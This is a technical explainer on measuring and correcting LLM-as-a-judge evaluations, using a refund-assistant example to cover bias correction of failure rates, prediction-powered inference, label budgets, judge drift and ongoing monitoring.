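$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_t t + w_k k)}}$$

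Suppose the expert's labels give $b=-2.5$, $w_t=4$ and $w_k=1$. A cold answer with the right date then has an 82 percent chance of passing, and a warm one with the wrong date has an 18 percent chance. The weights capture a trade-off that the expert may never have stated, but they can't capture that tone matters more when the customer is angry unless the team adds "cold reply to an angry customer" as a separate attribute.

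On held-out pairs, reweighting raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one dataset with unusually predictable labels reduced the gain to 4.0 points. For three of four judges, reweighting also did better than a rubric that named the same six attributes, and for the fourth it did about as well.

#### Fine-tuning

Cao and colleagues also compared reweighting with fine-tuning on the same four judges. The table shows percent agreement with the reference labels. "256 labels" means 256 from each of the 17 data sources.

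| Judge | Unchanged | Reweighted, 256 labels | Fine-tuned, 256 labels | Reweighted, all labels | Fine-tuned, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 69.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 75.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9 | 70.2 | 64.8 | 72.0 | 68.5 |

Fine-tuning on few labels made two of the four judges worse. Fine-tuning on the full set of about 37,500 pairs did best for three of them, but few teams will have that many expert labels. Reweighting needs far fewer. With 32 labels per source it made two judges slightly worse, and with 128 it improved all four by 1 to 3 points. The shop's 100 development answers are near the lower limit.

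Reweighting can't correct a judge's wrong verdict on an attribute, and the judges were less reliable on some of the attributes that matter most. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64 percent of the time. If a judge accepts an invented law as real, giving more weight to its accuracy verdict makes the result worse. The labels were general preferences and benchmark answers, so nobody has shown that the method captures a particular expert's standards.

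#### Sending hard answers to a person

A person still has to read some of the answers to catch what the judge misses. Szymanski and colleagues propose letting an LLM judge eliminate the worst versions of a system so that experts compare only the best ones. They didn't test this, and it would fail on the Polish exam, where the judge hardly distinguished the worst draft from the others.

Choosing individual answers for review is also difficult. Disagreement among LLM judges is an unreliable guide, because on the Thai exam, a panel of LLMs would have looked nearly unanimous on the answers that divided the examiners. It's safer to choose by topic, using the expert's labels to find where the judge is weak.

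Reading an answer costs the shop $2 and a bad answer that slips through costs $20, so reading the answers that the judge has passed pays off if more than one in ten of them is bad, assuming the reader catches every bad one. The judge misses half of the gift-card failures. If 30 percent of gift-card answers are bad, then about 18 percent of those it passes are bad, and someone should read them all. If only 5 percent are bad, then under 3 percent of those it passes are bad, and reading them all would cost more than it saves. The shop's gift-card failures came from an enriched sample, so the expert still has to label a random batch of gift-card answers to find out which case applies.

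## Using the judge at scale and keeping it accurate

The owner wants to know what share of the assistant's answers are bad. The shop runs its judge on 5,000 recent answers, and the judge fails 850 of them, or 17 percent. The true share is probably different, because the judge fails some good answers and passes some bad ones.

### From flagged answers to a failure rate

On the test set, the judge caught 14 of 20 failures and wrongly failed 6 of 80 good answers. It therefore failed 20 answers in total, exactly as many as the expert did, because its six misses and six false alarms cancelled out. With these error rates, they cancel only when a fifth of all answers are bad:

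| True failure rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 32.5% |

The judge overstates low failure rates and understates high ones, so improvements look smaller than they are. If the shop halves the true failure rate from 40 to 20 percent, the reported rate falls by only 38 percent.

The correction takes a few lines of algebra. Call the true failure rate $f$. The judge flags bad answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and good answers at a rate of one minus its specificity, so

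$$\text{flagged rate} = f\cdot\text{sensitivity} + (1-f)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{\text{flagged rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1} = \frac{0.17+0.925-1}{0.70+0.925-1} = 0.152$$

The corrected failure rate is 15.2 percent, or 760 bad answers. As a check, the judge would correctly flag 532 of those and wrongly flag 318 of the 4,240 good answers, for a total of 850 flags. More than a third of its flags are false alarms, and it misses 228 bad answers.

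Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to LLM judges and tested it on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They measured GPT-4.1 mini's error rates as a judge on a tenth of the votes, then used them to correct the win rates calculated from its verdicts on the rest. The uncorrected win rates were biased for all six chatbots in the test, and the correction removed most of the bias.

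### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The 15.2 percent depends on three measured quantities, and each has its own sampling error. The approximate variance is

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-f)^2\,\frac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_{\text{pass}}}+f^2\,\frac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_{\text{fail}}}\right]$$

where $p$ is the flagged rate among $n$ answers, $m_{\text{pass}}$ and $m_{\text{fail}}$ are the numbers of passes and failures in the labelled set, and $J$ is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the shop's 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 25 percent. The shop has been assuming that one answer in 20 is bad, and that figure only just fits.

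Judging more answers would hardly narrow the interval, because the flagged rate contributes only 3 percent of the variance, compared with 27 percent from sensitivity and 70 percent from specificity. Specificity matters most because most answers are good, so a small error in the false-alarm rate affects thousands of them. To measure how many failures the judge misses, the expert should mostly label likely failures, but estimating the failure rate also requires labels for plenty of good answers. A rule of thumb from Lee and colleagues gives about 29 failures for every 71 passes here, fairly close to the shop's 20 and 80. With five times as many labels of each kind, the interval would run from roughly 11 to 20 percent.

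The expert could also skip the judge and label 100 answers drawn at random from the 5,000. If 15 percent were bad, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the judge and its 100 test labels, so using the judge would make this estimate less precise.

Lee and colleagues work out when a judge does help. If the judge can grade unlimited answers and the labelled sample is reasonably large, the judge with its correction gives a lower variance than the same number of human labels alone when

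$$f(1-f)\;\ge\;\frac{(1-f)\,\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})+f\,\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{J^2}$$

For the refund judge, the left side is 0.13 and the right side is 0.23. To meet the condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85 percent on both in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are bad. It needs about 91 percent when 15 percent are bad and about 96 percent when 5 percent are. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, GPT-4.1 mini met it.

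The correction is still useful to a team that already has an enriched test set, because it can measure the judge's error rates on that set, though not the failure rate directly.

### When the correction fails

The formula allows the failure rate to differ between the labelled answers and live use, but it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. An enriched sample can easily break this assumption. If many of the labelled failures came from complaints, the judge may catch fewer than 70 percent of failures in live use. Its specificity in live use may be higher than 92.5 percent, because many of the labelled passes may be answers that looked suspicious but turned out to be fine.

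Small differences in specificity change the corrected failure rate considerably. The corrected rate is 11.7 percent if specificity in live use is 90 percent, and 18.5 percent if it is 95 percent. The formula can also return a negative number, such as −2.4 percent if the judge flagged only 6 percent of answers. That would mean that the false-alarm rate had been overestimated or that the sample was unrepresentative by chance.

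Dividing by $J$ magnifies all these errors. For the refund judge, $J$ is 0.625, so an error of one point in the flagged rate becomes 1.6 points. For a judge close to chance, with a $J$ of 0.1, the same error becomes 10 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an example in which both problems occur. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the benchmark's answer key supplied the true results. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. One of the judges, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. These are its estimates of Gemma's lead:

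| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |

The wrong model came out ahead in the raw verdicts, and correcting them with shared error rates made that result look even more certain. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful.

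The shop could make the same mistake when it compares a new version of its assistant with the old one. If the new version writes warmer answers and the judge is more lenient towards them, correcting the scores with the judge's error rates on the old version's answers would make the new version look better than it is. Fiedler recommends labelling some outputs from each system and checking whether $J$ differs between them. But passing this check isn't enough. On maths questions, Mistral Large showed no clear difference in $J$, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically level.

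*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) found that the difference in a judge's accuracy between two domains was also a poor guide to whether recalibrating it for the new domain would help.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine a judge with human labels is prediction-powered inference, or PPI. The expert labels a random sample of the answers that the judge has graded. The team measures the average gap between the expert's labels and the judge's on that sample, and adds it to the judge's average over all the answers:

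$$\hat f_{\text{PPI}} = \text{judge's rate on all answers} + (\text{expert's rate} - \text{judge's rate on the sample})$$

Suppose the judge fails 17 percent of the 5,000 answers. The expert labels a random sample of 100 and fails 17 of them. The judge fails 20 of the same 100, of which the expert failed 12 and passed eight. The judge therefore overstates the failure rate by three percentage points on the sample. Subtracting those three points from its 17 percent rate on all the answers gives an estimate of 14 percent.

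The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the expert's rate and gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

$$\hat f = \text{expert's rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on all answers} - \text{judge's rate on the sample})$$

The judge flags 20 percent of the sample but only 17 percent overall, which suggests that the sample has more bad answers than usual. The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0 for a useless judge to nearly 1 for one that agrees perfectly with the expert. The best weight here is about 0.53, which lowers the expert's estimate from 17 percent to 15.4 percent.

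| Method, using the same 100 random labels | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's labels alone | 17% | ±7.4 points |
| PPI | 14% | ±7.1 points |
| PPI++ | 15.4% | ±6.1 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 12% | ±10 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large random samples, PPI always has lower variance than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. It also shows that for pass-or-fail labels, no method can do better than PPI++ in large samples without further assumptions.

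PPI requires the labelled answers to be a random sample. On the shop's enriched test set, the judge and the expert each failed 20 answers, so the average gap is zero and PPI would leave the misleading 17 percent unchanged. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because it allows the labelled set to have a different failure rate from the unlabelled answers. A team with an enriched set should use that formula, which relies on sensitivity and specificity, and a team that can draw a random sample should use PPI++.

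PPI++ also did better in Fiedler's biology example, where it used labels from both models. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was three times the true lead, and its interval excluded the true lead. No correction can extract much information from a judge that is close to guessing.

#### Small samples and significance tests

Most theory about PPI assumes large samples, but teams often have only a few dozen labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) adapts PPI to small samples in a free Python package called evalstats and tests the package in millions of simulated studies.

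Researchers often report high agreement between the judge and people, then run ordinary significance tests on the judge's raw scores. When Arawjo simulated biased judges scoring on a 1-to-5 scale, these tests produced false positives most often at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". For pass-or-fail labels, higher kappa did reduce the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be 37 percent at a kappa of 0.81.

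This makes sense if the judge is slightly biased toward one of the systems. Noisy scores hide the bias, but when the scores are otherwise accurate, it shows up in a test on a thousand scores as a difference in quality. The PPI-corrected tests kept false positives close to the intended 5 percent.

Uncorrected judge scores can lead to a false finding even when the judge agrees well with trained raters. In a demonstration on real data, six LLM judges scored 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Their average score agreed well with trained raters on a random sample of 30 essays per topic (weighted kappa 0.66). The difference between topics was significant in the judges' raw scores ($p=0.0002$) but not in the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays ($p=0.47$). With the correction, the difference in the judges' scores was no longer significant ($p=0.31$). Over 300 random choices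 of which essays to label, the corrected test gave a significant difference 5 percent of the time.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 random labels for each system being compared, and evalstats won't run PPI on fewer than 15. These labels must be separate from the ones used to revise the judge's prompt. The judge must also be accurate enough, as measured by $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its labels and the expert's. At 0.4, PPI++ gets as much information from each human label as from about one and a half labels without the judge. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. The refund judge's $\rho^2$ on the random sample is 0.33, so it is only somewhat useful.

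### How many answers the expert has to label

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same idea into a planning tool. First work out how many human labels you would need without a judge, and call this $n^*$. If the judge grades $N$ answers, the number of random human labels needed for the same precision is

$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^* - \rho^2}$$

In Kim's example, a study that would need 200 human reviews without a judge needs only 65 with 2,000 judge ratings and a $\rho^2$ of 0.7. More judge ratings soon stop helping, because the number of human reviews, $n$, can't fall below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here.

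Suppose the shop wants to know its failure rate to within three points. Without the judge, the expert would have to label about 540 answers. With the judge's 5,000 verdicts and a $\rho^2$ of 0.33, about 380 are enough, which saves the expert more than seven hours. If better prompting raised $\rho^2$ to 0.6, the number would fall to about 235. Before spending another week on the prompt, the shop can therefore work out how much expert time a better judge would save.

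The formula's accuracy depends on the guess for $\rho^2$, which a small pilot can easily overestimate. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value.

It also seems sensible to label more answers where the judge is weak, such as those about gift cards, and fewer where it is strong. This saves less than you might expect. In Kim's calculations, it reduced the number of labels by at most about 13 percent, and by barely 2 percent when the judge's quality differed only moderately between the groups. If the shop does this anyway, it has to weight the labels to undo the uneven sampling. (Adding more judges can *increase* the number of labels needed, because the team has to learn how to combine their verdicts, as Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, show.)

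### Judge drift

All these figures describe the judge on the answers it graded this month. By next month, customers may be asking about a new loyalty scheme that the policy expert never saw while labelling. Kleinkop and colleagues call the resulting loss of agreement judge drift. The judge's model and prompt can stay exactly the same, because the change is in what the judge has to grade. (In criteria drift, the expert's standards change instead.)

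The PromptOps experiments on an online shop's chatbot used 600 conversations in German and English. For each turn, the researchers averaged the human ratings for bias, toxicity and personalization into one score from 1 to 5. In each run, the judge received a stream of 500 turns, and the software could learn only from turns the judge had already received.

The five optimizers were GEPA, SIMBA, the rubric rewriter and two methods that search for the best set of examples to put in the prompt. By default, they ran after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 turns. To cause drift, Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly changed the mix of human ratings after turn 214, about halfway between two scheduled updates. They tried six settings with each of two judges, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemma 4, and ran each setting nine times.

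Just after the shift, all 12 settings lost some of their advantage over the original, unrevised prompt, and some runs became worse than it. By the end, all 12 were clearly ahead again, but most hadn't regained their earlier lead. These are median reductions in error, compared with the original prompt, on one type of stream:

| Judge and method | Before the shift | Just after | After the next update | At the end |
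|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, rubric rewriting | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, GEPA then example search | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemma 4, rubric rewriting | 59% | −11% | 16% | 39% |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| Gemma 4, example search | 40% | 40% | 34% | 32% |

Rubric rewriting did very well before the shift but worst after it, while searching for examples gave Gemma a smaller but steadier gain. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect the rewritten rubrics had become too specialised, though they didn't test this.

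The paper doesn't discuss it, but its figures also imply that the shift mainly hurt the prompts that the software had fitted to earlier conversations. On these streams, the original prompt's average error with GPT-5.4 nano fell after the shift, from roughly 0.8 points to 0.6, and with Gemma it hardly changed. By default, each update learned only from turns since the previous update and checked the result on the batch before that. A team that revises its prompt from recent mistakes should therefore keep its older labels in the development set.

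#### Updating on a schedule or after errors

Kleinkop and colleagues also tried updating the prompt whenever the judge's average error over the last 20 or 50 turns reached a threshold. They tested this with two optimizers and GPT-5.4 nano, on the same type of stream. The most responsive setting, with a window of 20 turns and a threshold of 0.4 points, did best. It reduced the overall error from 0.59 to 0.49 with GEPA and from 0.53 to 0.47 with rubric rewriting. Seven of the eight combinations matched or beat the fixed schedule. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.55 for GEPA on the fixed schedule, which would make the gain smaller.)

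The improvement may have come from updating more often rather than from reacting to errors. The judge's error was usually above 0.4, so the most responsive setting probably ran an update almost every time its window filled, perhaps 20 times or more instead of six. The study doesn't include a fixed schedule with equally frequent updates, which might have done as well.

The experiment's biggest simplification is that the software received a human rating for every turn as soon as the judge had graded it, and treated that rating as correct. No shop has such feedback, and one that did wouldn't need a judge. If the policy expert labels 50 answers a month, a window of 20 takes nearly two weeks to fill and contains about three failures. The study shows that repeatedly revising the prompt can restore lost agreement, but not how quickly a team could do so with sparse, late and sometimes mistaken labels.

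### Has the judge changed, or the assistant?

Suppose the judge's flagged rate jumps from 17 to 23 percent in a week. The assistant may have become worse, or the judge's model may have been updated by its provider without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two causes with anchors, a fixed set of human-labeled items that the current judge keeps regrading. The assistant can't affect these items, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human labels, the judge has changed.

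The test also has to allow for daily checks of the results. A conventional test with a 5 percent error rate gives many false alarms if a team repeats it after each new item. In Li's simulations, it raised an alarm on 75 percent of streams where nothing had changed.

Li replaces it with a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the gap between judge and human labels has moved in a particular direction. After each anchor, the software multiplies the gambler's money by

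$$1+\lambda\,(g_0-g)$$

where $g_0$ is the average gap at the start, $g$ is the new gap, and $\lambda$ is a stake chosen before seeing it. (A second gambler bets on the opposite direction.) If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that fair bets *ever* turn $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, however long the game goes on. The team can check the total as often as it likes and raise an alarm when it passes a high enough threshold.

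When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system being judged. A stricter judge prompt was harder to identify because it also lowered the system's scores, but the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in every run on another.

The refund shop can take the simpler approach of regrading all 100 of its labeled test answers every week to see which verdicts have changed, since each run costs less than 20 cents. It should first run the set several times in one day to learn how many verdicts vary by chance. It also has to keep these answers out of any prompt revision.

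Anchors can't detect judge drift in Kleinkop and colleagues' sense. A judge may grade last year's answers as well as ever but fail on questions about the new loyalty scheme, and only fresh labels can reveal that failure.

### When to label again

Different changes call for different amounts of the expert's time:

| What has changed | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Runs the new judge on the existing labelled answers. The expert labels new ones only if the team revises the prompt using those answers. |
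| The assistant's model or prompt | Has the expert label a sample of the new version's answers, because the judge's error rates may be different on them. |
| The refund policy | Has the expert relabel every old answer that the new rule affects, then updates the judge's prompt and tests it. |
| The flagged rate, with no known cause | Reruns the anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the expert labels a random sample of recent answers. |
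| Agreement on fresh labels | Reads the disagreements and, if they share a cause, starts another round of revision. |

Some changes happen without an announcement, so the team also needs to label a regular sample. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes how Netflix does this. Each week, at least three people label each of about 300 short texts that explain Netflix's recommendations. The sample has a fixed mix of texts that the judge passed at once, passed after revision and rejected. It favours newly added titles, where drift is most likely to show first.

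Netflix compares the judge and each rater with the majority label. It raises an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any measure, overall or on new titles. An alert leads to a new round of tuning, but a person reviews the new rubric before it goes live, and the old one stays available. No alert occurred during a five-week trial with tens of millions of members, so Netflix has not yet tested the retuning step in live use.

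This rule doesn't penalize the judge for a week of hard cases if people also find them hard. But one careless rater can let a bad judge pass. If three raters catch 95, 90 and 88 percent of failures, the judge has to catch at least 84 percent. If the third rater catches only 70 percent, the judge's minimum falls to 59 percent.

The people reading the samples also noticed problems that the agreement scores didn't show. Some explanations compared two stand-up specials that shared surface tags but came from very different cultures, and others met every criterion but were confusing. Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines when such a pattern recurs.

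The refund shop can manage with much less. Suppose the expert labels 50 random answers a month without seeing the judge's verdicts, which takes a little over two hours. At the test set's disagreement rate of 12 percent, judge and expert should disagree on about six. If the team investigates whenever they disagree on 11 or more, it will have a false alarm about one month in 30, which gives it roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If agreement fell to 75 percent, the team would have about a three-in-four chance of noticing in the first month. Smaller falls would take longer to notice, so the team should also look at total disagreements over several months.

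The team can use the same 50 labels to estimate that month's failure rate with PPI++, as long as it calculates the estimate before anyone uses those answers to revise the prompt. The team can then add the answers to the development set to keep it current with what customers are asking.
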